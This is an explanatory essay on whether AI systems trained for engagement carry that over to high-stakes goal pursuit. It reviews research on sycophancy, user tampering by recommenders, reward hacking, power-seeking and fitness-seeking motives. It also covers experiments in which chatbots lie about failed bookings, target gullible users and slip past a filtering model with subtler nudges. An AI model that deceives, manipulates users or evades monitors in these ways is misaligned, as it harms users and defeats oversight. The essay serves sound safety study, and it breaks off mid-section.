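# Whether AI systems optimised for engagement in low-stakes settings generalise to high-stakes goal pursuit

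## What the question asks

Engagement optimisation means training or selecting an AI system by how much attention or approval it wins, measured by clicks, watch time, replies, ratings, votes or sales. Social networks order their feeds this way, and some chatbot developers use their users' ratings in training. Most of these systems' individual actions are trivial, such as playing the next video or answering a question about dinner.

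The question is whether an AI system's success at winning engagement in low-stakes settings is evidence about what it could or would do when its actions have serious and irreversible consequences. Researchers call it *transfer* when something gained in one setting carries over to another, in this case from engagement to high-stakes goal pursuit. A high-stakes action is one that can do serious harm before anyone can correct it, such as wiring a company's savings abroad or deleting a hospital's only copy of its records. Goal pursuit means choosing actions over several steps because they bring about an outcome, and adapting when something gets in the way. A bot that loses its account, opens another and rebuilds its audience there is probably pursuing a goal in this sense, while one that posts a single misleading joke is not.

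In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to try to do what people want, offered a test for whether an output is optimised for an outcome. Suppose an observer cannot tell which of two outputs would lead to the outcome. If learning which one the system chose makes the observer think that output is more likely to lead there, it counts as optimised for the outcome. Christiano's example was human extinction, but the test works as well for followers or money. Using it doesn't require deciding whether machines have real desires. Two people can reach different verdicts on the same system, because the test depends on what the observer knows.

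As far as the published literature shows, nobody has trained a model for engagement and then tested it on high-stakes goal pursuit. The available evidence comes from training experiments, trials with people and the record of deployed products, and each covers only part of the question.

### Three systems that work for attention

A feed ranker is the simplest case. It writes nothing and only decides the order in which a user sees posts. X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes the code of its ranker, which it first released on 20 January 2026 according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A model reads the user's history and predicts the probability of fifteen reactions to each candidate post, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

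$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Welcome reactions have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report, a pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19. A quarrelsome post with chances of 5%, 4% and 0.1% scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35 and ranks first, although it is half as likely to be liked and ten times as likely to be reported. People at the company choose the weights, and a different choice could reverse the order. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the same arithmetic in the code that Twitter released in 2023, the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula.

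The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. X has separate filters for spam and violence, but none of its fifteen predictions is about whether a post is true or whether the user will be glad next week to have read it. Christiano's example of a proxy, in the interview with Filan, is a system that tries to make a camera show happy humans. The easiest way for a weak system to do this may be to please people, but a powerful one could score just as well by taking control of the camera. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well through a flaw in the measure. The ranker is also close to what researchers call a *myopic* system, one that optimises only the immediate result of each output. It scores a post by the reactions to that post, and the formula has no term for the effect of a year of such posts on the reader.

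A chatbot writes its own text, so training on approval changes what it says as well as what people see. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or ratings to change its behaviour. One way to do this is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses, each response gets a numerical score called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can come from paid graders, another model or the users themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the advantages of user feedback: it costs nothing, serves the company's commercial interest and lets the chatbot adapt to each person.

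In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update of GPT‑4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. This is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the cost of truth or of their own interests. OpenAI made several changes in the same update and thinks only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift, so the episode does not isolate their effect. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

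A developer who corrects myopia by rewarding distant results also starts to reward planning. Christiano asks Filan to imagine an AI that writes his emails. He could judge each email when it is sent, after the friend replies, or after three years, based on how the AI's choices affected the friendship. The longer he waits, the more easily he can tell a good email from a bad one, but the more room the system has to manipulate the measures he uses to judge.

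The example closest to the worry is an agent that posts for an audience. An agent here is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as posting or making payments, instead of only answering. Truth Terminal, a language model with its own account on X, is one example. An audience can shape such an agent without reinforcement learning if the operator keeps the versions that do well and drops the rest, because this selects for engagement. Models can also be trained on an audience's votes. *KARMA* (2026) used Reddit conversations and the engagement they drew to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a response would be received. It then used reinforcement learning to train other language models to produce responses with high predicted scores. Those models improved at recognising humour and classifying sentiment, though the gain in LLaMA models may have come from the reward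 model also being a LLaMA. These skills are far from serious harm, but the project shows that audience votes can serve as a training signal for a general language model.

### Two meanings of "low stakes"

In the everyday sense a setting is low-stakes when its content is trivial. Jokes are low-stakes and medical records are not.

Christiano proposed a different sense of "low-stakes" in 2021, which is the relevant one here. A setting is low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, because people can correct errors before anything irreversible happens, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. This is a strong condition on the world around the system, because it requires that the system cannot corrupt its own training, or seize resources from people, faster than they can collect new data and retrain it.

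Christiano argues that under that condition, constant retraining is enough, provided the reward captures what people care about. When the world changes, the system will behave badly for a while, but its trainers add the bad results to the training data and the total harm stays small. He also stated this idea formally. Let $\rho$ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, assuming good behaviour afterwards, and let $k$ be the number of decisions made before training catches up. The aim is for the system to fall short of a well-behaved one by at most the order of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ over $T$ decisions. Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks as $T$ increases.

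If the worst possible post causes a loss of 1 unit and 100 posts go out between retrainings, the formula permits a total loss, ignoring constants, of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units after a million posts, or a tenth of a unit per post. If a single post could instead cause a loss of a million units, the permitted loss would rise to 100,000 units per post, making the guarantee worthless. The mathematics behind the bound also holds only for convex losses, roughly those with a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but Christiano expects, on informal grounds, that something similar holds for them.

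The proviso about the reward matters a great deal for engagement, because retraining moves a system towards whatever its trainers reward. If they reward clicks, retraining on a steady supply of fresh data will teach the system to write fewer posts that fail to win clicks, but it will leave alone or reinforce its tendency to win clicks by doing harm.

A joke account can be low-stakes in the everyday sense but not in Christiano's. If it has two million followers, one post announcing that a certain bank will not open tomorrow could start a run before the operator notices. The account also fails Christiano's condition if it has a wallet or can edit the data on which its operator retrains it, even if its jokes don't change. Conversely, a program that sorts planning applications does serious work, but its setting is low-stakes in Christiano's sense if a clerk checks each decision and can reverse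 it within the month.

The GPT‑4o update falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day. The company could correct its error, but a user who had acted on the chatbot's encouragement that weekend may not have been able to, because rolling back the model would not restore a lost job or marriage.

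Christiano's definition also separates two ways of doing great harm, one of which is a single decisive act. He told Filan to imagine a system that works well except that, in one of every quadrillion decisions, it starts killing people. At a billion decisions a day, this would take more than 2,700 years, on average, to happen for the first time. The flaw therefore could not be detected by measuring average performance, which is what engagement figures do.

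The other way is accumulation, which a low-stakes setting does not prevent. The effect of placing one post in a feed may be negligible, but billions of placements change what a country talks about. Christiano's default picture of failure, in a future where machines do most of the thinking, is similarly gradual. He compares humanity to a rich man who gives his subordinates instructions, finds that nothing happens, and can never work out whom to hold accountable. Accumulated harm is serious, but it need not involve any transfer of behaviour to high-stakes settings. A ranker that makes its users angrier year by year is doing the job it was built for, at scale, and that is not evidence that it would sabotage a power station.

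### Capability, disposition and means

Three things might carry over from engagement to high-stakes action, and people debating the question often mean different ones. *Capability transfer* means that a skill learned for engagement, such as persuasion, also works for high-stakes goals. *Disposition transfer* means that a tendency learned for engagement, such as deceiving to score well, also appears in high-stakes tasks. *Gain of means* is the acquisition of money, followers or access that can serve other goals, whether or not the system itself changes.

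The distinction between capability and disposition roughly matches one that Filan suggested to Christiano. If a system's choices correlate with some outcome, the direction of the correlation is something like the system's intent, and its strength is something like the system's ability. Christiano went along with this but warned that real networks are likely to be fragmented, without one tidy set of beliefs and desires.

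Imagine a bot called Quip. Its operator starts with an ordinary language model, lets it post jokes, and fine-tunes it every week on the likes and reposts they get. After a year, Quip has 400,000 followers, who can send it tips.

A researcher could test for capability transfer by giving the same high-stakes task to Quip and to the model it started from. For example, both might write emails asking staff to hand over their passwords, in a test the employer has approved. If more people comply with Quip's emails, a year of optimising for reposts has improved a dangerous skill. This is plausible, as Christiano remarks that an AI that had sent a hundred billion emails could know far better than he does what gets a response. But the test would not show whether Quip would write such an email without being asked.

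Testing for disposition transfer requires a *propensity evaluation*, which measures what a model tends to do when free to choose, rather than what it can do. Suppose Quip has learned to pass off invented stories as true because true ones get fewer reposts. The researcher puts it in charge of a company's backups, rewards it for each finished job, makes one backup fail, and checks whether Quip reports the failure. The researcher should run the same test on the starting model and on a copy that had as much fine-tuning on a different reward, since otherwise a bad result might come from fine-tuning in general. A model may also behave better than it would in real use if it recognises the test, which is called evaluation awareness.

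There is a low-stakes relative of this test in the work of Williams and colleagues, who trained a booking assistant on ratings from simulated users. The booking tool failed, the users could not see that it had failed, and they marked the assistant down for admitting it. The assistant learned to lie that the booking had gone through. What remains unknown is whether a habit like that survives a change of task and a rise in the stakes. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would help with the stakes. It would hold a rule of conduct fixed, along with the importance of keeping it, then raise the value of completing the task and count how often the model breaks the rule. A rising count would mean that behaviour in cheap cases understates behaviour in expensive ones; a flat count would make the cheap cases a fair guide. To bear on Quip, the experiment would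 also have to start from a model trained on engagement. (In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour well outside that set, which is one reason to take the possibility seriously.)

Even if Quip does report the failed backup as a success, that wouldn't show how skilled it is at deception. It might lie so clumsily that the first person to open the log finds out, or be unable to carry a deception through more than one step.

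Showing a gain of means doesn't require testing the model. It is enough to count what the account gained over the year and show that Quip, or whoever controls it, can use those gains for something other than jokes. If the starting model replaced the current one, the account would still have its 400,000 followers and its tips, and so would anyone who stole the password. Even if Quip is no more persuasive or inclined to deceive than it was on the first day, $\rho$, the largest loss that one post can cause, has risen with every follower.

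## Theoretical arguments for and against transfer

There are theoretical reasons to expect engagement optimisation to change the model as well as the size of its audience. This optimisation may reward planning, the pursuit of influence, or a general drive for approval that shows up in other work. These arguments depend on assumptions that hold for only some engagement systems.

### Changing users to win clicks

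Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that maximises clicks can raise its score by making its users more extreme. He reasoned that the algorithm does better with users whose clicks it can predict, that people with extreme political views are more predictable, and that what people see affects what they want. In his view, a good enough optimiser will find this out without anyone intending it. Russell thought that this was already happening on social media, and blamed it for the resurgence of fascism, among other things.

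The argument only works if the algorithm looks ahead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a feed shows a user one post today and one tomorrow. If it shows content the user already likes, the chance of a click is 0.5 each day, for an expected total of 1.0 clicks. If it shows polarising content, the chance is only 0.4 today, but the user becomes more partisan and the chance rises to 0.8 tomorrow, for an expected total of 1.2. A myopic system, which maximises only today's clicks, shows the liked content, while a system that plans over both days polarises the user.

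Many reinforcement learning systems fall between these two, because they multiply each later reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Such a system polarises the user when

$$0.4 + 0.8\gamma > 0.5 + 0.5\gamma,$$

that is, when $\gamma$ is above one third. The effect on the user also has to be large enough. Even with no discounting, tomorrow's chance of a click must rise above 0.6 to make up for the clicks lost today.

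*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) turns Russell's worry into a definition and tests it in simulation. An algorithm has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its expected reward. *User tampering* is the case where the event is a change in the user's opinions. An algorithm exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Like Christiano's test for optimisation, this definition does not require deciding what the algorithm wants.

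Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They added a rule, loosely based on studies of polarisation, that seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, which the user rarely clicked on, and in the second half it collected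 clicks from a user who was now more partisan. With centrists, whose opinions it could not usefully move, it recommended what they already liked. It applied the same strategy to simulated users who had not appeared in training.

This shows that a standard learning algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, but it can't show that one exists for real users, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built it into the simulation. Training runs repeatedly arrived at the polarising strategy, even though a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most-clicked source did about as well.

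Most recommenders have been myopic in the past, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that keeping them myopic to avoid this problem is harder than it looks. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if it behaves that way. In the two-day example, the incentive to polarise is present in both cases but not revealed to the myopic system.

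In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs half a point in the current round and adds a full point in the next. An agent trained only on its current reward should therefore defect, and with simple training methods it did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many such agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each was still trained only on its current reward. One cause is that the selection step can judge results over a longer period than the training does. Even without selection, Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ learned to cooperate in three of five runs, because when an agent usually repeats its last action, cooperation and high reward occur together.

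This matters for engagement because companies select systems as well as train them. A company that trains a ranker on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version retains the most users over a month has added a selection step of this kind. Quip's operator has also added one if he discards the versions whose audiences stop growing.

Myopic recommenders also change their users' preferences, though less than recommenders trained with reinforcement learning do. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared how simulated users' preferences moved under different recommenders with how they would have drifted under random recommendations. By the paper's measure of unwanted change, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning was 35% worse than a myopic one, which was 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences.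 The paper described long-term optimisation as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta, but added that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that feeds change people much. Changing what a person wants is hard, and an algorithm may gain far more by matching content to tastes the person already has. Introducing someone to a channel they go on to watch also raises future clicks, without changing their preferences in any troubling sense. The objection that random variation would hide any effect is weaker. To detect a gain of 0.01 clicks per user in the two-day example, an experimenter would need roughly 80,000 users in each group, and a large platform has many times that. It is much harder to work out which of the thousands of posts a user saw last year changed what they click on today.

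Even if Russell is right, his argument only partly supports transfer to high-stakes action. It gives a reason to expect a system to plan how to change people's opinions, but the aim would still be to get clicks. The Q-learner learned a set of values for recommending one of three news sources, which are of no use for any other task. A language model might be different, because the same network that learns to write popular posts can also send emails and run programs.

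### Influence as a means to other ends

In these simulations, changing opinions is useful because it leads to clicks. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that money, access, influence and continued operation are useful for so many goals that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek them. Krueger and colleagues trace such concerns to Steve Omohundro's 2008 work and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

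If this is right, a trivial goal gives no protection. An agent that pursued only reposts would have a reason to take over other people's accounts, or to stop its operator from switching it off. The same low-stakes goal would lead to high-stakes actions as soon as they were available and worthwhile, so no tendency would have to transfer from one kind of task to another.

The argument assumes a good deal about the system. It must have actions that gain resources, and it must be able to predict, or learn from experience, that those actions will help later. It must also look far enough ahead. Suppose that an action costs $c$ in reward today and adds $g$ to the reward at each of the next $H$ steps. Ignoring discounting, it is worth taking only if

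$$gH > c.$$

Suppose Quip could spend an evening on unpopular posts that flatter a famous account, losing 50 reposts but gaining one extra repost on every later post. This would be worthwhile only for a system that looks more than 50 posts ahead. A myopic system has $H = 0$, so it would never give up reward now to get more later.

A feed ranker such as X's can order posts but can't open an account or spend money, and it is close to myopic. Even very accurate predictions of replies would not be evidence that it would seek resources.

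An agent with a wallet and its own social media account is closer to meeting the conditions for transfer. It can spend money and post publicly, and its language model has learned something about how money and fame work from its training text. It may still lack a long planning horizon, because fine-tuning on the reposts of each post rewards each post separately. An operator could lengthen the horizon by rewarding monthly growth instead.

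Instrumental convergence applies to goals in general, so it gives no special reason to worry about engagement. An agent rewarded for running a warehouse efficiently over a year would face the same incentives. But engagement is unusual because an audience is both a resource and a large part of the score. A warehouse agent would have to work out that influence could help it manage stock, whereas a system trained for engagement gains influence by doing its task well, and its training reinforces the behaviour that gained it. It could therefore gain a great deal of influence without any plan to use it.

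### One drive or many habits

Whether Quip would behave differently in charge of a company's backups depends on which tendencies its training produced. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has a hypothesis about how training on approval produces sycophancy. Developers reinforce answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of answers that echo their beliefs. A model that tries many answers will sometimes echo a user, receive a better rating and become more likely to do so again. Over many tasks, this strengthens whatever part of the network produces the echoing, and the model learns to echo beliefs as well as answer questions.

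Turner makes a similar argument about power. If an agent often completes tasks by acquiring money or computing power, training reinforces that behaviour, and the agent may later reserve more computing power than a job needs. Neither argument requires the agent to have a long-term goal. Turner expects such agents to seek power in unfamiliar settings too, but in ways that don't look like parts of a larger plan.

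*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how training could instead produce a single goal that applies to every task. Mallen assumes that strong training leaves a model with motives that make it score close to the maximum. A single goal has an advantage because every task reinforces it. A distant goal, such as gaining power in ten years' time, could also make a model score well, but only if the model takes the extra step of reasoning that scoring well now will help later. If training never uses that step for anything else, it may weaken, leaving a goal very close to the score itself. Mallen calls models with such goals *fitness-seekers*.

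Fitness-seekers could differ in what they seek. One might pursue the reward for a whole *episode* (a set of actions that share a reward), another might pursue the reinforcement of each single action, and a third might pursue being the model that the company deploys. They would often behave alike in training and differ elsewhere. If Quip pursued reward and expected its score to count only finished jobs, it would report the failed backup as a success. If it pursued deployment and expected its operator to replace dishonest versions, it might report the failure. An honest report therefore would not rule out a fitness-seeker. If Quip had only learned to invent funny stories, it would have no particular reason to lie about a backup.

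Mallen also argues that the danger depends on the time horizon over which a model seeks reward. A model rewarded after building one piece of software has little time to seize control, while one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might find that seizing control is the best way to get a high reward. He also sees "genuine ambiguity" about what a reward-seeking model would do when no reward is available. It might act as if it were still in training, or its developers might keep training it during deployment.

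He calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. One alternative he lists is what he calls *kludges*, patchworks of narrower motives that together score just as well. This is the main reply to the idea of a drive that holds across tasks. Training rewards behaviour, so if a collection of local habits earns the same score as a general drive for approval, the score does not favour the drive.

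Mallen's reasoning implies that a general drive is less likely in Quip than in a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The advantage of a single goal is that it works across many different tasks, and Quip has only one task. For a model that only posts jokes, "write jokes that people repost" is as simple as "get a high score" and earns exactly as much reward. A general assistant whose users rate it on essays, tax questions and marriage advice is a better candidate, because a separate habit for each task would be far more complicated to learn.

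Local habits can still be unsafe, because they depend on the cues present in training, and the stakes may not be one of them. A chatbot that has learned to agree with confident users might well agree with a confident doctor about the wrong dose of a drug. The habit is narrow, since it would not lead the chatbot to falsify a backup log, but the chatbot has not learned to drop it when an error could kill someone.

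### Rule-breaking as the stakes rise

*Alignment by Socialization* gives a mathematical account of how behaviour could depend on the stakes. An agent must choose between finishing a task and keeping a rule. Let $V$ be the value of finishing the task and $C$ the importance of the rule. One kind of agent, which the paper calls a fixed linear policy, weighs the two with fixed weights $a$ and $b$ and breaks the rule with probability

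$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aV - bC)}}.$$

Suppose both weights are 1 and the rule has an importance of 5. The agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time when the task is worth 2, 50% when it is worth 5, and about 95% when it is worth 8. Because $C$ stays fixed while $V$ grows, some task is always valuable enough to make the agent almost certain to break the rule, even if people have never approved of that. The designer could set $a$ to zero, but the agent would ignore the value of the task everywhere and never choose the task more than half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

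The other kind of agent keeps a record. If it has met a situation $n$ times, and people rewarded breaking the rule in $k$ of them, it breaks the rule with probability

$$P = \frac{1 + k}{2 + n}.$$

The 1 and the 2 represent the agent's starting assumption of even odds. After 138 cases in which people never rewarded breaking the rule, the agent's estimated probability that breaking it will be rewarded is 1/140, or about 0.7%. The formula does not include the value of the task, so raising that value does not change this probability as long as the agent treats the valuable case as the same kind of situation. If it treats the case as entirely new, it falls back on even odds. The same reasoning applies if the agent averages over several similar situations, as long as the task's value does not affect which ones it counts as similar.

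High stakes here means that finishing the task is worth a lot, not that an action can do serious harm. Greater harm would normally make the rule more important, raising $C$ and making a violation less likely. If $V$ and $C$ both grow tenfold, the linear agent becomes more likely to make the choice it already favoured. With a task worth 4 and a rule worth 5, it breaks the rule 27% of the time, but at ten times the stakes it does so about once in 22,000 times. If the two values are swapped, the violation rate rises from 73% to almost 100%. A low-stakes test could therefore make an agent look either more or less dangerous than it would be when the stakes are high.

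The paper also reports experiments with small neural networks whose main inputs were the two numbers $V$ and $C$. During training, $V$ never exceeded 3, and people never rewarded breaking an important rule. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions always kept such rules within that range. When $V$ reached 6, they broke them in 83% of cases, or 69% if their training had also replayed old experience. Networks trained to predict which action people would reward broke them in only 8% or 9% of cases, though one that received an extra input marking the important rules reached 43%. The first result is more worrying because training on a system's own rewards is closer to engagement optimisation, and tests within the trained range would have found no violations. But these networks are tiny, and their behaviour may be weak evidence of how a language model would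 behave.

The same model can also describe how an agent loses a rule it learned before engagement training began. Suppose the record-keeping agent has seen 100 cases in which people rewarded keeping a rule, and then moves to a setting that rewards only finishing the task. It takes 100 cases there before the agent is as likely to break the rule as to keep it, but after only 12 it will more likely than not have broken the rule at least once. An agent that gives recent experience more weight can lose the rule much faster. In one example from the paper, seven cases are enough, however long the agent had kept the rule. Likes would have a similar effect on Quip if people gave them to funny posts whether or not the posts were true.

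The paper's proposed experiment, which raises the value of a task while keeping the rule fixed, would also test these predictions about retraining. It would use an open-weight language model, one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. In one phase, human judgments would decide which action earns a reward. In the other, an automatic scorer would reward finishing the task whether or not the model followed the rule. The experiment would run the phases in both orders, with and without replay of earlier examples, and under both training methods tried on the small networks. The experimenters would then raise the task's value beyond the range seen in training, and measure how quickly the automatic scorer undoes what human judgments taught and how much human feedback it takes to restore it. The paper reports no results from this experiment. Replacing the automatic scorer with audience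 votes could test engagement directly.

The mathematics also assumes that the agent can't influence what people reward. Changes in people's judgments can lead the record-keeping agent to break the rule, even though the value of the task can't. If the agent could change those judgments, as Russell fears feeds do, its record would fill with cases in which people rewarded breaking the rule, and it would start to break the rule no matter how little the task was worth.

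## Experiments that train models on audience and user approval

The arguments so far rest on small simulations, tiny networks and reasoning about what training rewards. Since 2024, researchers have also trained full language models on approval and looked at what changed besides their approval scores. In the two main experiments, other language models simulate the users, since training on real people would be expensive, and hard to justify when the chatbot learns to encourage drug use.

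### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues began this line of research in November 2024 with an experiment in which a booking assistant learned to lie. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chatbot with about eight billion parameters.

In each round of training, the chatbot talked to a new batch of simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They then used KTO, a training method that needs only separate good and bad examples, to make the chatbot more likely to write replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to write replies like those in the thumbs-down ones. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped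 rising.

Besides the booking task, there were three settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to gamble, steal, take drugs or hurt someone, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, users wondered whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. In the third, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and rewarded agreement.

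Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit says she is thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets, and the trained chatbot calls the plan clever and tells her how to hide it. The political chatbot, which had tended to agree with users before this training, came to endorse the most extreme views. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

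The setting about risky choices comes closest to goal pursuit. Simulated users who went ahead with the risky action had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It therefore raised later ratings by changing what users did in between, which is how Russell expects a feed to raise later clicks. But if this was a plan, it covered only two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced little more harmful behaviour than training on one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method. Until someone successfully trains a language model over longer conversations, the prediction that longer horizons bring more manipulation rests on theory and simulated recommenders.

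The simulation also favours bad behaviour, because the booking tool always fails and risky actions always turn out well for the user in the short term. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation can emerge and do not claim to measure how often it would. For evidence from real people, they cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and programming questions were right.

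### Harm aimed at a few users

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles described these 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage the worst habits of these users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

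The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster when the profile did not mention gullibility and the susceptible half of users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue. In another version, the opening message did not distinguish the two groups, so the chatbot could identify susceptible users only from the later conversation. It did so imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

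Harm of this kind is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible and a developer reads 100 random conversations, there is a 13% chance that none involves a susceptible user. A standard test that contains no such users will miss the behaviour however many questions it includes. Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots a test of toxic language and published tests of sycophancy, which check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. The scores often did not change even when every user in training had been susceptible. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

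They then tried two ways of preventing the problem. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to switch from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to a subtler tactic, talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag these nudges as harmful, although its input included the failed booking and its instructions named hiding errors as an example of deception. In the therapy setting it removed most of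 the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Williams and colleagues also asked a therapy chatbot to write private notes before replying. In these notes, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, a man three days off methamphetamine asks whether a small dose would get him through the working week, and one reason the chatbot notes for agreeing is that it will "keep him coming back to therapy". This is weak evidence that the chatbot had a goal of retaining users, because the prompt pressed it to keep asking itself why it wanted to do what it was doing, and a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its answer.

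Testing the trained chatbots on new tasks gives better evidence on disposition transfer. The harmful habits carried over easily to topics left out of training, and in some cases to different settings. A chatbot trained only to advise people about risky choices consistently lied to users about failed bookings. Williams and colleagues do not give a rate for this, but the lie is similar to the one in the test proposed for Quip, in which the bot reports a failed backup as a success. The stakes in the booking task are lower, because a traveller without a ticket can usually buy another, while a company that discovers after a fire that it has no backup may lose its records for good. The experiment did not vary how much harm the lie could do, so it can't show whether the habit would weaken, persist or grow as the stakes rose.

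### Competing for an audience

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from individuals, but a system like Quip has to please a crowd and compete with other accounts for attention. El and Zou (2025) trained models for this kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title is their term for competitive success that a model gains by behaving worse.

The study used two open-weight models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions required the models to stay true to the source, so any fabrication violated the instructions.

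GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog. Each character read two texts about the same item, wrote their thoughts on both, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

El and Zou compared two ways of training on these choices. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two texts for the same item, each with some reasoning beforehand. The audience votes, the losing text is thrown away, and the model trains on the winning text and its reasoning, so that it becomes more likely to write something similar. In the method they call *text feedback*, the model does all of this and also trains to predict what each of the 20 characters wrote about the two texts. The idea is that a vote says only which text won, while a comment may say which part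 of it appealed. Training by text feedback minimises

$$-\log \pi(m^{*} \mid a) \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, $a$ is the source item, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two candidate texts, $m^{*}$ is the winner and $t_i$ is the comment from character $i$. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

The simulated audience usually preferred the trained models' texts to the original models', but only by a small margin. After text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons and Llama's campaign speeches won 54.9%. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved, winning 50.1% after rejection fine-tuning and 50.5% after text feedback.

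To test whether the gains would hold for real people, El and Zou showed paid participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asked which description would make them more likely to buy. One description came from the original Llama and the other from the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% that the simulated audience had given it.

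This is modest evidence that the capability transfers from simulated buyers to real ones. El and Zou's significance test treats the 925 answers as independent, but they came from only 38 people judging the same 49 products, so one participant's taste or one especially good pitch could affect many answers. If the answers carried only as much information as 250 independent ones, the result would barely reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The participants also only said what they would prefer to buy and spent no money.

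### How much worse the texts became

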